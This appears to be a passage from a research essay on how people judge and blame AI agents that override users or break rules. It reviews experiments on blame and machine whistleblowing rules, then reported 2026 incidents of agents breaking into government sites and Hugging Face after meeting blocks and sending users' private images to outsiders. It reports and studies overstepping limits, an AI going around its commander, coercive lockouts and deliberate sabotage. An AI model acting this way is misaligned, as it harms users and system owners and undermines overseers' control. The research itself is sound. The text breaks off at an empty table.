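The best evidence for the fourth view is about blame. In Maninger and Shank's second study, participants thought that the AIs had behaved almost as badly as the humans but blamed them far less. On five-point scales, the average wrongness rating across all the scenes was 3.41 for AIs and 3.56 for humans, while the average blame rating was 2.34 for AIs and 3.88 for humans.

Maninger and Shank explain the difference with a 2014 theory by Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe, in which people assign blame in several steps. People first decide whether someone caused a bad event, and then whether they did it on purpose. If it was on purpose, people consider whether the reasons were good. If it wasn't, they consider whether the person had a duty to prevent the event and was able to.

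Participants answered questions about most of these steps. They rated the AIs' ability to change what happened at 2.01 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.60 for the humans. They thought 44% of the AIs' acts were intentional, compared with 82% of the humans'. When Maninger and Shank took these answers and the wrongness ratings into account, they no longer found a reliable difference in blame between AIs and humans for the authority scenes. The main reason people blame an AI less seems to be that they think it couldn't have done much else and didn't mean to do what it did.

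Two findings complicate this for the weather AI. In the authority scenes, seeing a good reason for the act reduced participants' blame of a human more than their blame of an AI. This fits the tendency Hidalgo and colleagues describe for people to judge humans more by their intentions. Also, for most kinds of violation, participants gave more blame the more wrong they thought an act was, but the increase was smaller for an AI than for a human. Maninger and Shank found no such difference for harmful acts, so if the AI's message had got soldiers killed, being a machine might have reduced its blame less.

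Research on real incidents also finds that people blame AIs less. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, took cases in which people had reported an AI doing something wrong and wrote nearly identical versions about a human. In two studies, participants judged the humans' actions more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy. Seeing both versions instead of one made no significant difference, so participants weren't lenient toward the AI just because they lacked a comparison.

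Participants often said that the AI was programmed and so had not intended the result. They either held the humans fully responsible or excused them for making a mistake. Shank worked on both this paper and the one with Maninger, so similar results from an unconnected team would strengthen the evidence.

Banks's review cites Wilson and colleagues as finding that people generally blame AIs more than humans, which is the opposite of what they found. Wilson and colleagues state their result clearly, so the citation is probably an error. Banks also cites her own 2021 experiments, in which 402 people watched videos of a robot or a woman answering moral dilemmas and another 92 met one of them in person. These experiments give that claim little support, because participants mostly rated a bad answer as equally bad whoever gave it, and differences in the responsibility they assigned were slight.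 Participants who met the robot in person did rate its unfair answers as worse than the woman's were rated, but they were rating the answers, not assigning blame.

In those earlier experiments, people trusted a robot less when it gave bad answers, regardless of how responsible they thought it was. When people judged the woman in person, their trust also depended on how responsible they thought she was. A commander who blames the programmer for the AI's message may therefore still refuse to use the AI again.

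### When people remember who built it

If people judge machines more leniently because somebody programmed them, reminding people of the programmers might increase that leniency. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave such a reminder to some of the 1,002 US adults in their experiment. Participants read about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it onto a side track, where it would kill one. They then judged the repairman at the switch, the robot at the switch, or the engineers who had programmed the robot.

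| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | They should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot, with a mention that the company's engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The reminder made people about nine percentage points less likely to think that the robot could permissibly divert the train (p = 0.029), even though the robot did the same thing. Chen and Xie suggest that people may dislike engineers turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or may object to anybody giving such a decision to a machine. Some of the written answers fit the second explanation. When the story mentioned the engineers, the share of participants whose main reason was that robots lack moral agency rose from 7.6% to 12.4%. Chen and Xie used a language model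 to sort these answers and call the analysis exploratory.

This experiment counts against the idea that people excuse what a machine does when they're told it was programmed. If anything, they seem to become more suspicious of the act once they know that somebody planned it. Chen and Xie didn't say whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data, and people might be less suspicious if they thought the engineers hadn't chosen the behaviour. The experiment also doesn't test blame directly, because someone can think that a programmed robot shouldn't divert the train and still put all of the fault on the engineers, and the robot doesn't disobey anyone.

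Blame can also shift between a machine and a person who acts alongside it. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people. The studies used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. Participants put more blame on whichever of them had broken a norm, whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

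If this holds for the weather scene, people who fault the commander for a careless request will blame the AI somewhat less. But Meier and colleagues tested a trade-off between two parties who were both acting at the time, whereas a programmer has usually finished work long before anything goes wrong. Responsibility may also move past the commander, since Hidalgo and colleagues found in *How Humans Judge Machines* that giving work to an AI tends to concentrate responsibility higher up the chain of command.

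Meier and colleagues found that people blame humans and machines alike. This conflicts with the results from Shank's team and differs from those of a shared-driving study described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. In that study, almost 5,000 people judged accidents in which both a human driver and an intelligent car had made mistakes, and they put more of the blame on the human.

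Perhaps the difference is in how independent the machine seems. Meier and colleagues described machines that acted autonomously, while many of Maninger and Shank's were simple devices, such as a weight-loss kiosk that calls a customer fat. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (*Why people judge humans differently from machines*, 2022) tested this kind of explanation by varying how much of a mind a machine appeared to have. According to Chen and Xie's summary, the more able people thought a machine was to plan and act, the more they judged it by its intentions, as they would a human.

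If so, the fourth view will persuade fewer people as AI agents become more independent, and it may already have lost some support. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, say that people widely regard AIs as moral agents responsible for their actions, and their subtitle is "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One". An AI that bypasses a commander to contact a superior could then damage people's opinion of both its developer's systems and other companies' systems.

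### Condemning the AI and blaming someone else

The interviews complicate the claim that a machine can't be insubordinate. Banks's participants talked about the weather AI, more than the other AIs, as if it had acted independently and on purpose. P17, for example, said that it "just did something unpredictable". Some also complained of insubordination.

None of the participants talked about the AI in the betrayal scene as disloyal, as Maninger and Shank's argument about social bonds would predict. But they readily saw the weather AI as disobedient, most likely because it had a commander to disobey.

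But the way people talk isn't a perfect guide to what they believe. Office workers who say the printer refuses to print don't think it has a will. Banks doesn't report how often her participants used intentional language, and none of them judged a human officer who did the same thing. If they had, all 28 might have condemned him, and many might have blamed him more severely than anyone blamed the AI.

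Several participants both criticised the weather AI and held humans responsible for what AIs do. P01 called its conduct rebellion, and elsewhere attributed AI's inaccuracies to programmers' shortcomings and to users who don't think critically. P23 saw bad uses of AI as a problem with people, but Banks also lists P23 among those who found the weather AI aggressive.

These opinions don't contradict each other, since wrongness and blame are separate judgements. If a dog gets out of a garden and bites the postman, everyone will agree the bite was bad. Most will blame the owner who left the gate open, especially if the dog had bitten someone before. They will probably also call the dog vicious.

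The theory of blame shows where people might disagree about the weather AI. Almost everyone will agree that it caused the analysis to reach the generals, but they may differ on whether it acted on purpose. Someone who doesn't think it did will look for a person who could have prevented this, and will probably blame the developer or whoever gave the AI access to the generals. Someone who thinks it did will consider its reasons, and "My analysis is superior" is a poor one. That person may blame the AI, and can still blame the developer for building it that way. Banks cites research in which people who thought an AI had intentionally caused harm blamed both the AI and its developer.

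Banks didn't ask about blame, so all 20 people who condemned the AI could still believe that the fault lies with people. To find out how many do, a researcher would have to ask them to divide the blame among the AI, the commander, the developer and the officer who put the AI into service.

Maninger and Shank worry that if people blame a machine for direct harm, it could become a scapegoat and let its manufacturer escape scrutiny. They also think a machine with a place in a human hierarchy could undermine authority without the moral backlash a person would face.

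## Whether the organisation's rules and chain of command decide the verdict

Before judging the weather AI, many of the people Banks interviewed wanted to know whether its behaviour fitted the organisation's norms and protocols, and what its user preferred and had told it beforehand.

The user's preferences and earlier remarks help show whether the user consented, but protocols are rules that neither the user nor the AI made. If headquarters has a standing order to send every storm forecast straight to the generals, the AI did what it should have done, and the commander had no right to hold the forecast back. If the rule is that everything goes through the commander, the AI broke it, even if this commander wouldn't have minded. The scene includes neither rule, so participants had to guess.

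People can want to know the rules without thinking that the rules settle the matter. The five people with mixed verdicts counted a breach of protocol against the AI, but thought safety could generally outweigh it. Others might think that an organisation's approval would have made the same message perfectly acceptable. The oppression scene is useful for examining that idea because participants named the approval they had in mind.

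### A worker locked out for 48 hours

The AI in this scene judges a worker's activity inadequate and disables everything except work functions for 48 hours. The worker protests that they have a right to rest and that nobody can work continuously, but the AI refuses to give in, saying, "Conformity to my plan is the only way forward."

Twenty-one of the 28 participants called this bad. Fifteen complained of domination, meaning that the AI forced the worker to do things, took away freedoms, or acted like a director or a nanny. P18 said it had stopped being a tool and become "more like baby monitor... but with, like, with a stick". Nine complained that the AI took on powers it did not deserve. It reminded P10 of the Borg in *Star Trek* and P11 of *1984*.

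Most of the seven people with mixed verdicts were unsure whether the worker had requested the lockout or a manager had approved it. Some of those who condemned the AI said they would judge it differently if it were a management bot the company had approved, or if it were applying measurable productivity targets.

Participants mentioned the worker's request and the manager's approval together, but the two would excuse different things. If the worker told the AI on Monday to lock them out and ignore any complaints, the AI is following one of the worker's instructions against another. The question is then whether Monday's instruction still holds on Tuesday night, when the worker is exhausted. A manager's approval doesn't make the AI's treatment of the worker any better, because the worker never agreed to it and still can't rest.

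In the terms of moral foundations theory, a manager's approval therefore removes the subversion, because the AI is now doing what the organisation wants. The AI still oppresses the worker, because the organisation can't consent to a loss of liberty on the worker's behalf, and the approval mainly gives the worker somebody else to be angry with. Some participants evidently thought a sanctioned management bot would be acceptable, so they may have believed that employers are entitled to this much control. Banks doesn't report how many would have changed their verdict.

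A manager's approval may not have mattered to at least one participant. P14 objected to building an AI with the power to control a person's computer at all, and didn't think this should "be a capability in my mind". In P14's view, an AI could search the company documents somebody had put in its bag, but it should not "reach its hands out of the bag and start grabbing other things".

The lists of participants under each theme allow a rough check on whether the same people condemned both AIs. In both the weather scene and the lockout, the number of people listed equals the number who condemned the AI, so the lists probably show who condemned it.

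| | Condemned the lockout AI | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Condemned the weather AI** | 15 | 5 |
| **Did not** | 6 | 2 |

If the two verdicts were unrelated, the expected number of people condemning both AIs would be 20 × 21 ÷ 28 = 15, which is the number in the table. Knowing that someone condemned one AI therefore didn't help predict their verdict on the other. P05, who defended the weather AI because it was protecting the team, is listed among those who found the lockout AI domineering. With only 28 people, a moderate connection could easily go undetected, and the table depends on a guess about what the lists mean. But it shows no sign of a general attitude for or against AIs that override people. Participants seem to have judged each situation separately, as one would expect if context matters as much as they said it did.

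People who say that context matters may not change their minds when the context changes, though. Banks never told participants that a manager had approved the lockout, or that the army's protocol required the AI to write to headquarters. Evidence of how people respond to such information has to come from experiments.

### A missile strike with the commanders' approval

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three experiments, with 720, 549 and 556 participants, about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that commanders have already approved. Launching the missile may kill a child, while cancelling the strike protects the child but may allow a terrorist attack. Depending on the version of the story, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

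Participants who were willing to judge the machines held them to the same norm as the pilot. More than 80% said the agent should launch the missile, whether it was the pilot or a machine. They apparently didn't think that a machine has a special duty to hold fire, or that only a human may make an exception for a child.

People blamed the human pilot more than the machines for cancelling the strike, and less for launching it. Malle and colleagues explain this by how people see the pilot's place in a command structure. If he launches and the child dies, he can point to the commanders who approved the strike, but if he cancels, he has gone against their judgement. On this account, people less readily see a drone or an AI as part of such a structure, so the commanders' approval does less to excuse it for launching and less to condemn it for cancelling.

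Malle and colleagues' explanation implies that rank and protocol weigh more heavily in judgements of people than of machines. The public would then judge a captain who bypassed the commander more harshly for breaking the chain of command than it judges the weather AI, and having a rule on her side would help her more. This is surprising because people think machines are for following rules, so one might expect rules to matter more when a machine is judged.

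In one condition, the pilot had full authority to make the decision. A pilot with that authority doesn't defy anybody by cancelling, so if people had been blaming him for defiance, they should now blame him less. The result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). If the grant of authority had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers conventionally want less than 5%. That cutoff doesn't separate proof from refutation, so the most direct test of whether the command structure was responsible for the blame left the question undecided.

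### What the differences in blame mean

Malle and colleagues report two of the differences, 7.2 and 9.6 points, after subtracting the main effects, which are the overall difference between agents and the overall difference between decisions. The 7.2 points are therefore not how much more people blamed the pilot for one decision than for the other.

Invented scores make the distinction clearer. Suppose that people rate blame from 0 to 100 and give these averages.

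| | Launches | Cancels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, raw score | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Machine, raw score | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Human, main effects removed | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Machine, main effects removed | 55 | 45 | −10 |

The overall average is 50, and the human and the machine each average 50, so there is no overall difference between agents to remove. Cancelling averages 55 and launching 45, so the calculation subtracts 5 points from every score for cancelling and adds 5 to every score for launching. The gap in blame between the human's two decisions shrinks from 20 points to 10. The machine, which people blamed equally for both decisions, now seems to get 10 points more blame for launching.

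The adjusted figures correctly isolate the interaction, or how much the effect of the decision depends on who makes it, which was the question. They don't measure how much people blamed the pilot or the AI. The effects in these experiments are also small. A commander's approval may shift people's blame a little, but far too little to decide whether they condemn the act.

### The people who would not judge a machine

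A larger problem is that the results for the machines come only from participants who were comfortable making moral judgements about them, which was 72% for the AI and 51% for the drone. The rest denied that the machine was a proper target for moral judgement.

This makes the groups much smaller. If 720 people were divided evenly among three agents and two decisions, each group would start with 120 people. A drone group would end with about 61, which would make small effects hard to detect.

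Leaving out people who think a drone can't do wrong also weakens the comparison between humans and machines. Random assignment makes groups alike only if nobody leaves them selectively. Almost everyone can judge a pilot, so the pilot groups remain a cross-section of the participants, but the drone groups do not. The people who remain in the drone groups might differ from those left out in their attitude to technology, the army or blame in general, and any of these could produce a difference in blame that has nothing to do with command structures.

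The participants excluded for saying that a drone can't be right or wrong were taking the fourth view, that a machine can't be insubordinate. The finding that people apply the same norms to pilots and machines therefore leaves out people who hold that view. Banks didn't exclude anybody on these grounds, so her 28 participants could include such people, unlike the group that judged the AI in the missile story.

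### A mine with no commanders

If people blame humans and machines differently because humans have superiors, the difference should disappear in a story where no superior approves the decision. Malle, Scheutz and others tested such a story in 2015, about a runaway mine train, which Chen and Xie later borrowed. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the human repairman 60 points of blame for diverting the train and killing one miner, and 12 for letting four die. The robot got 40 and 29 for the same decisions. As in the missile story, the decision affected blame for the human and the robot differently, so a chain of command isn't necessary for this difference to appear.

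The direction of the difference could support Malle and colleagues' explanation. The human was at a particular disadvantage for acting in the mine story, but was at a disadvantage for holding back in the missile story, where commanders had approved the action. The commanders' approval could have reversed the pattern. However, the stories also differ in their victims, setting and certainty of harm, since the train will definitely kill somebody and the missile only might.

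The difference between human and robot in the mine story disappeared when the story was changed. In an early draft of *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle report giving 199 people a new version. The main change was a new emphasis on how hitting the single miner would slow the train and so save the other four, which made his death the means of the rescue rather than a side effect. Participants gave 41.6 points of blame for diverting the train and 21.5 for not diverting it, with no reliable difference between human and robot.

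The order of the questions mattered too. When participants judged the repairman first, 14% said it was wrong of him to let the train run on, compared with 35% when they had just judged a robot that did the same thing. Scheutz and Malle speculate that people expect a machine not to intervene, and that the comparison then makes them expect more from a human. Since a few words about a train or the order of two questions can change judgments this much, the small effect of command structures in one missile story is not reliable enough to use until another team replicates it.

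### Rank or imagination

The missile paper appeared two years later as a book chapter, *AI in the Sky* (2019), which still attributes the differences in blame to how far people see each agent as part of a social structure. But in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) emphasise instead that people justify a human's decision by imagining what it was like to face it, and that they can't do this for a machine. People can picture the pilot staring at the screen and seeing the child, but they don't know what, if anything, the drone experienced.

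The two explanations are compatible, since somebody who imagines being the pilot will probably imagine the commanders as well, but they suggest different remedies. If the commanders' approval helps machines less because people don't see machines as having commanders, an army could give the AI a rank, a named superior and written orders, and make these public. People would then judge it more as they judge an officer, which would sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. If the trouble is that people can't imagine the machine's decision, a rank won't help much, and the AI will have to explain itself. Malle and Scheutz think that artificial agents will have to communicate their justifications explicitly if people are to understand and accept what they do.

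The weather AI has a place in a hierarchy, and the participants who complained of insubordination evidently noticed it. The AI also has a stated justification, but one that would not have excused a human officer either. A fairer test would vary the hierarchy and the justification separately, telling some readers that the AI reports to a particular colonel and others that it wrote to the generals because the commander had overlooked a storm.

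### Cancelling a strike and reporting over someone's head

The missile experiments are about an agent that cancels, while the weather AI reports. An organisation's rules bear on these quite differently.

A drone that cancels a strike goes against senior commanders and, at least for the moment, decides whether the strike happens. The weather AI goes against its immediate user by appealing to senior commanders, and it leaves the decision about the advance to them. The drone challenges the command structure's authority, while the AI could even strengthen it, since generals can't command well if their officers keep bad news from them. Someone with a strong respect for authority could therefore condemn the drone and approve of the AI.

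Cancelling may not be disobedience, because approval normally permits an action without requiring it, as when a bank approves a loan that the customer then decides not to take. A pilot who has approval to fire but sees a child may be using the judgement his superiors expect. Whether people blame him for defiance therefore depends on whether they read the approval as permission or as an order. The weather scene is similarly unclear, because participants didn't know whether the AI was forbidden to contact the generals or whether nobody had considered the possibility.

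For these reasons, we can't infer from the missile results how much a chain of command counts against an AI that reports upwards. But people have long experience of humans who report upwards, and organisations have written rules for them.

### Rules for a machine that informs on people

Whether the weather AI counts as a whistleblower depends on the definition, and *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two. Peter Jubb's 1999 definition, which comes from research on human whistleblowers, requires someone with privileged access to an organisation's information to disclose serious wrongdoing under the organisation's control to an outside body that could put it right. The weather AI doesn't meet this definition because it discloses no wrongdoing and writes to insiders. Agrawal and colleagues' 2025 definition, proposed for language models, covers any attempt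 by a model to send information beyond the conversation, even to an internal office, without the user's instruction or confirmation. The weather AI clearly counts as a whistleblower under this second definition.

Slavkovik and colleagues think the newer definition leaves out what makes whistleblowing difficult. A whistleblower breaks a duty of secrecy for the public's sake, so the act breaches the rules but is also something society wants to protect. They argue that machines should sometimes have a duty to report serious wrongdoing by the organisations that make or use them, but only through an authorised sequence of recipients: the internal compliance office, then an independent auditor, then a regulator. A machine may skip the compliance office if the case is urgent, and may move to the next recipient if the office fails to act. It may not send what they call "freestyle-emails" to some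 authority or post on social media.

They set out the conditions formally. The table restates them and applies them to the weather AI.

| Condition for protected whistleblowing | Weather AI |
|---|---|
| The disclosure breaks a duty of secrecy | Unclear, since the scene mentions none |
| It goes through an authorised reporting channel | Apparently not |
| It is aimed at the machine's producer | No, the person it goes around is its user |
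| The machine had privileged access to the information | Yes, it produced the analysis |
| It alleges serious wrongdoing | No, it only claims to be superior |
| The claim is coherent and reliable evidence doesn't contradict it | Unknown |
| It starts with internal compliance unless the case is urgent | No, though an approaching storm might be urgent |

A disclosure that breaks secrecy and uses a reporting channel but fails these tests counts as unauthorised, and the organisation may penalise it. The formal version divides all channels into those for ordinary interaction and those intended for reporting, and only a disclosure through a reporting channel can count as unauthorised. If email counts as ordinary interaction, the mechanism would not catch an AI that emails the generals, even though Slavkovik and colleagues want to prevent this behaviour.

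The third condition matters most for overrides. Slavkovik and colleagues say that an AI has at least two masters, the organisation that produces it and the person who uses it, and they reserve whistleblowing for reports about the producer. Their example is the software that asks website visitors for consent to collect their data, because studies have found that some sites collect the data even when visitors refuse. A machine could detect this and tell the producer. If nothing changed, it could tell an auditor, and eventually the users and regulators. The AI would then be siding with ordinary people against a company that knows much more than they do.

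Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about the user as a separate problem, which they compare to a doctor's duty of confidentiality. Exceptions are possible but need a strong reason. A smart speaker might overhear people planning a terrorist attack, or a smart house might detect marijuana smoke in a teenager's bedroom and call the police. The researchers want a very high degree of privacy at home and say governments should decide what such devices may report.

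On this account, the worst thing the weather AI did was go around its user when it had no wrongdoing to report. Its action would have been much closer to a justified exception if the commander had been hiding a known storm from his superiors. But military work isn't private life, and the generals presumably have a claim to see a forecast that affects their troops, whereas a teenager's neighbours have no such claim to know what is in his bedroom. The comparison with a doctor therefore fits a person's own chatbot better than an army's.

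These are arguments about what the rules should be, and Slavkovik and colleagues offer no data on whether the public agrees. Ratings of human whistleblowers give some idea of what people might think.

### How people see a human who reports

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares AI models with people who had read the same stories in earlier experiments. In one story, a physician named Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Bauer either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, rated how far each of four motives explained what Bauer did: duty, concern for others, self-interest, and a wish to harm or humiliate others.

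People judged Bauer differently depending on whom he told. They rated duty highly when he went to the compliance office and lowest when he said nothing. Their suspicion that he wanted to do harm was strongest when he went to the newspaper.

In a third group, 201 people explained in their own words why an insurance employee had reported colleagues for misleading customers, or had kept quiet about it. Between 72% and 74% mentioned duty when he had reported them inside the company or to the regulator. Depending on what he had done, 8.5% to 16.3% of the answers mentioned a wish to harm, get back at or embarrass the colleagues. Of those who read that he had stayed silent, 81% attributed it to self-interest.

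People credited the employee with duty about as often when he reported to the regulator, which is outside the company, as when he reported internally. Whether the recipient has a proper role in dealing with the problem seems to matter more than whether the report stays inside the organisation. Generals have a proper role in deciding on a military advance, so if people judged the weather AI as they judge Dr Bauer, its choice of recipient should have counted in its favour.

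The comparison is limited because the participants were explaining motives, and a person can believe that somebody acted from duty and still think the act was wrong. Bauer also has a fraud to report, whereas an officer who went to the generals with only confidence in his own analysis would probably seem ambitious. Finally, none of the participants judged a machine, and Malle and colleagues' results give some reason to think that a good official channel would help an AI's reputation less than a human's.

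The AI models interpreted the same stories much more kindly than people did. When completing a sentence about why the insurance employee had acted, Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, mentioned a wish to harm colleagues in at most 1% of its answers. On the six-point scale for Dr Bauer's sense of duty, its ratings were about the same as people's when he reported internally, 0.60 points higher when he went to the authorities, and 1.36 points higher when he went to the newspaper. Nine other models also rated the sense of duty of someone who went to the press higher than people did. Gemma readily mentioned malice when Wu and Shi gave the insurance employee a grudge, so it could recognise the motive, but unlike people it rarely suggested it unprompted.

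An AI agent that relied on its own sense of how people would see a report might therefore expect more gratitude than it would get, most of all for the most public disclosures. This is only a possibility, because Wu and Shi asked the models to explain other people's behaviour and did not let them report anyone. It still favours Slavkovik and colleagues' idea of fixing the permitted recipients beforehand, because an agent with a list of them has less need to guess how people will react.

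## Whether judgements of an imagined override carry over to real agents

Some of the people Banks interviewed found the weather scene unrealistic because they had never come across an AI that acted on its own. By autumn 2026, news outlets had reported several cases of agents breaking into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. People who condemned an imaginary AI might judge a real one more harshly, more leniently, or for different reasons.

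### Near and distant events

Construal level theory, which guided the order of Banks's questions, comes from the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. It holds that people think about an event more generally the further away it is in time, in place or in relevance to their own lives. For example, someone who agrees to help a friend move house next year thinks about friendship when they agree and, by the night before, about practical details such as the stairs.

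Banks cites a 2008 paper by Eyal, Liberman and Trope as showing that people judge a distant wrong more harshly than a similar one close to them. If this holds for AI, people should become more lenient towards overrides as agents become part of their lives.

A real event can still feel distant. A break-in at an Australian government website really happened, but to a nurse in Ohio it may feel no closer than the weather scene. Her own assistant emailing her landlord without asking would be very close, even though no newspaper would report it.

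Banks treats her scenes as the near end of the scale and her opening questions about AI in general as the distant end. The scenes are more concrete, but a detailed story about a military AI is still remote from the life of a caregiver or a web developer. Her study therefore mainly compares general thoughts with specific ones, and it can't show how people judge an override that affects them.

### What people complained about before seeing a scene

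Only six of the 28 participants began with something negative when Banks asked what LLMs are and how they work. Their only specific complaints about AI itself were that it takes jobs, gives inaccurate information, mangles its sources, and sounds confident when it is wrong, and each came up once.

People made more complaints when they described using these systems, mostly about inaccuracy and unwanted AI features. P14 had asked an AI how to jump-start a car. The answer left out which way to connect the cables and didn't mention turning on one of the cars, but "it sounded really confident". When asked about LLMs in general, 14 people mentioned drawbacks, including errors, lost jobs, bias and heavy use of energy and water.

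By then, seven participants had not mentioned anything bad that an AI does. Six of them were not native English speakers or had a non-Western accent or vernacular, so Banks suggests that language may be one reason. They may also have thought she wanted positive answers. Yet six of the seven later appear in her lists of complaints about the weather AI, so their early silence evidently didn't mean they would tolerate an override.

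Banks then asked directly how AI can be bad, and all but two people gave an example. The table shows what they talked about.

| Theme | Examples | Mentions | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable information | Errors, deepfakes, poor data security | 25 | 14 |
| Harm to people's welfare | Laziness, lost jobs, encouraging suicide | 13 | 8 |
| Loss of human agency | Surveillance, AI getting out of control | 12 | 6 |
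| Bias | Racism, political censorship | 10 | 6 |
| Poor performance | Outages, repeated errors, extra work | 9 | 5 |
| Inauthenticity | Imitating feelings, blurring fact and fiction | 8 | 5 |
| Illegal acts | Breaking copyright, helping criminals | 4 | 4 |

Loss of control therefore came up only after a direct question, and from at most six people. They had in mind an AI that takes over the world or trains itself without human direction. None of the examples Banks lists here resembles an assistant overriding its user.

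Conversely, people who had complained in general about intrusive AI or overreliance on it didn't raise these complaints about the scenes, although Banks thought the scenes gave them reason to. She suggests that the faults people noticed only in the scenes, such as acting without authorisation, may worry them more, because these affect their own privacy and whether the AI works for them. If she is right, asking people how much they fear AI is a poor way to find out what they would think of a particular override.

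### What the public learned in 2026

In the case closest to an ordinary user's experience, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on healthcare on 18 June when it ran into blocks. According to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, it then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website, and gained access to three other government systems. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in September that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The website holds overall statistics, and individual people's claims are in separate systems.

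In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without any human telling them to. OpenAI then began reviewing its agents' past behaviour. Business Today's *US agencies hit as OpenAI bots bypass website security controls* reports that agents had also collected data from US government websites, including the Census Bureau's. OpenAI said this information was ultimately public. It described the incidents as "model misalignment", meaning the agents had pursued legitimate tasks by unauthorised methods.

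The investigation also found at least 53 cases in which agents took private images from people's ChatGPT sessions and sent them to outsiders. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but the company admitted that these transfers were improper. Most of Banks's participants were ambivalent about the betrayal scene, in which an AI used a person's chats to improve itself and make money. The image cases involve similar consent, but strangers received the material, so someone who was untroubled by the betrayal scene could easily condemn these transfers.

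Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has documented OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. Days after the institute published its report, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Her criticism, though it came from the developer, is close to the most common complaint about the weather AI.

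The Medicare case differs from the weather scene in ways that matter for the verdict.

| | Weather AI | Medicare agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who was bypassed | The user | The website's owner |
| Apparent purpose | Getting a superior analysis to the generals, perhaps for safety | Finishing its research |
| Manner | Dismissed the commander's approval | No reported rudeness |
| Earlier refusal | Unclear | Yes, it had met blocks |
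| What it put at risk | A military decision and possibly lives | The security of government systems |

The weather AI failed its user, while the Medicare agent arguably went too far in serving its user. People who object to an override as a failure to do the job, or as arrogance, would have less to object to in the Medicare case. People who insist on authorisation would have more, because the agent worked around a refusal. P05 was persuaded by the excuse that the AI was protecting people, which doesn't apply to an agent that was trying to get statistics.

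The public also heard competing explanations. Albanese described the agent in terms that would suit a stubborn person, whereas OpenAI's term, "misalignment", sounds more like a defect. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling gaps that people have left in its instructions. Readers could reasonably conclude that the agent was defiant, faulty or badly instructed.

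Officials mostly criticised the company. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken two to three months (reports differ) to tell those affected. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and claimed that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. YAC News is little known, so its report should be treated with some caution. A state can sue a company but not software, so lawsuits don't show whether the public thinks the agents themselves did wrong.

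### What pollsters asked

In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, conducted over four days ending on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* also reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%. But even if the August sample was just as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points, so the rise doesn't show that the incidents changed many minds.

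CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 US adults about something closer to overrides between 16 and 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents were worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more were worried about people using AI to harm others. Similarly, most people in Banks's interviews brought up human misuse. But worry is about future harm, and people who fear human criminals more than rogue agents can still blame an agent for what it did in Australia.

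An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked Americans from Ipsos's KnowledgePanel to rate possible risks from the growth of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported in October that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. That description covers both an agent that breaks in by itself and a criminal who uses AI to do it.

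Two British surveys address responsibility indirectly. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), dated 25 September, asked in a single question about AI companies' ability to control their models and to stop others using them to hack confidential data. Respondents who trust a company to do only one of these can't answer accurately. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reports that one in seven Britons fear that AI agents could get them into legal trouble. People may fear being held legally responsible without thinking they should be.

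None of the polls found measures how wrong people think an agent's unauthorised act was, how they would divide the blame, or whether the agent's purpose matters to them. The polls show that the public was uneasy about AI and wanted more control over it, but someone who gave the most negative answer to every question could still excuse an agent that broke a rule to save a life.

### One AI's sabotage and the reputation of the rest

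Experiments provide more specific evidence on how news about one agent might affect opinions of another. In the first of two experiments, Manoli and colleagues had 720 US adults read about a personal assistant at a company, either a human or a chatbot. The assistant either installed software normally or deliberately installed malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do immoral things, such as breaking the law against the orders of an authority figure. They also rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general.

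In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about all AIs and all humans instead of just assistants. The table shows how immorally they expected each group to behave.

| Group | After normal conduct | After sabotage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
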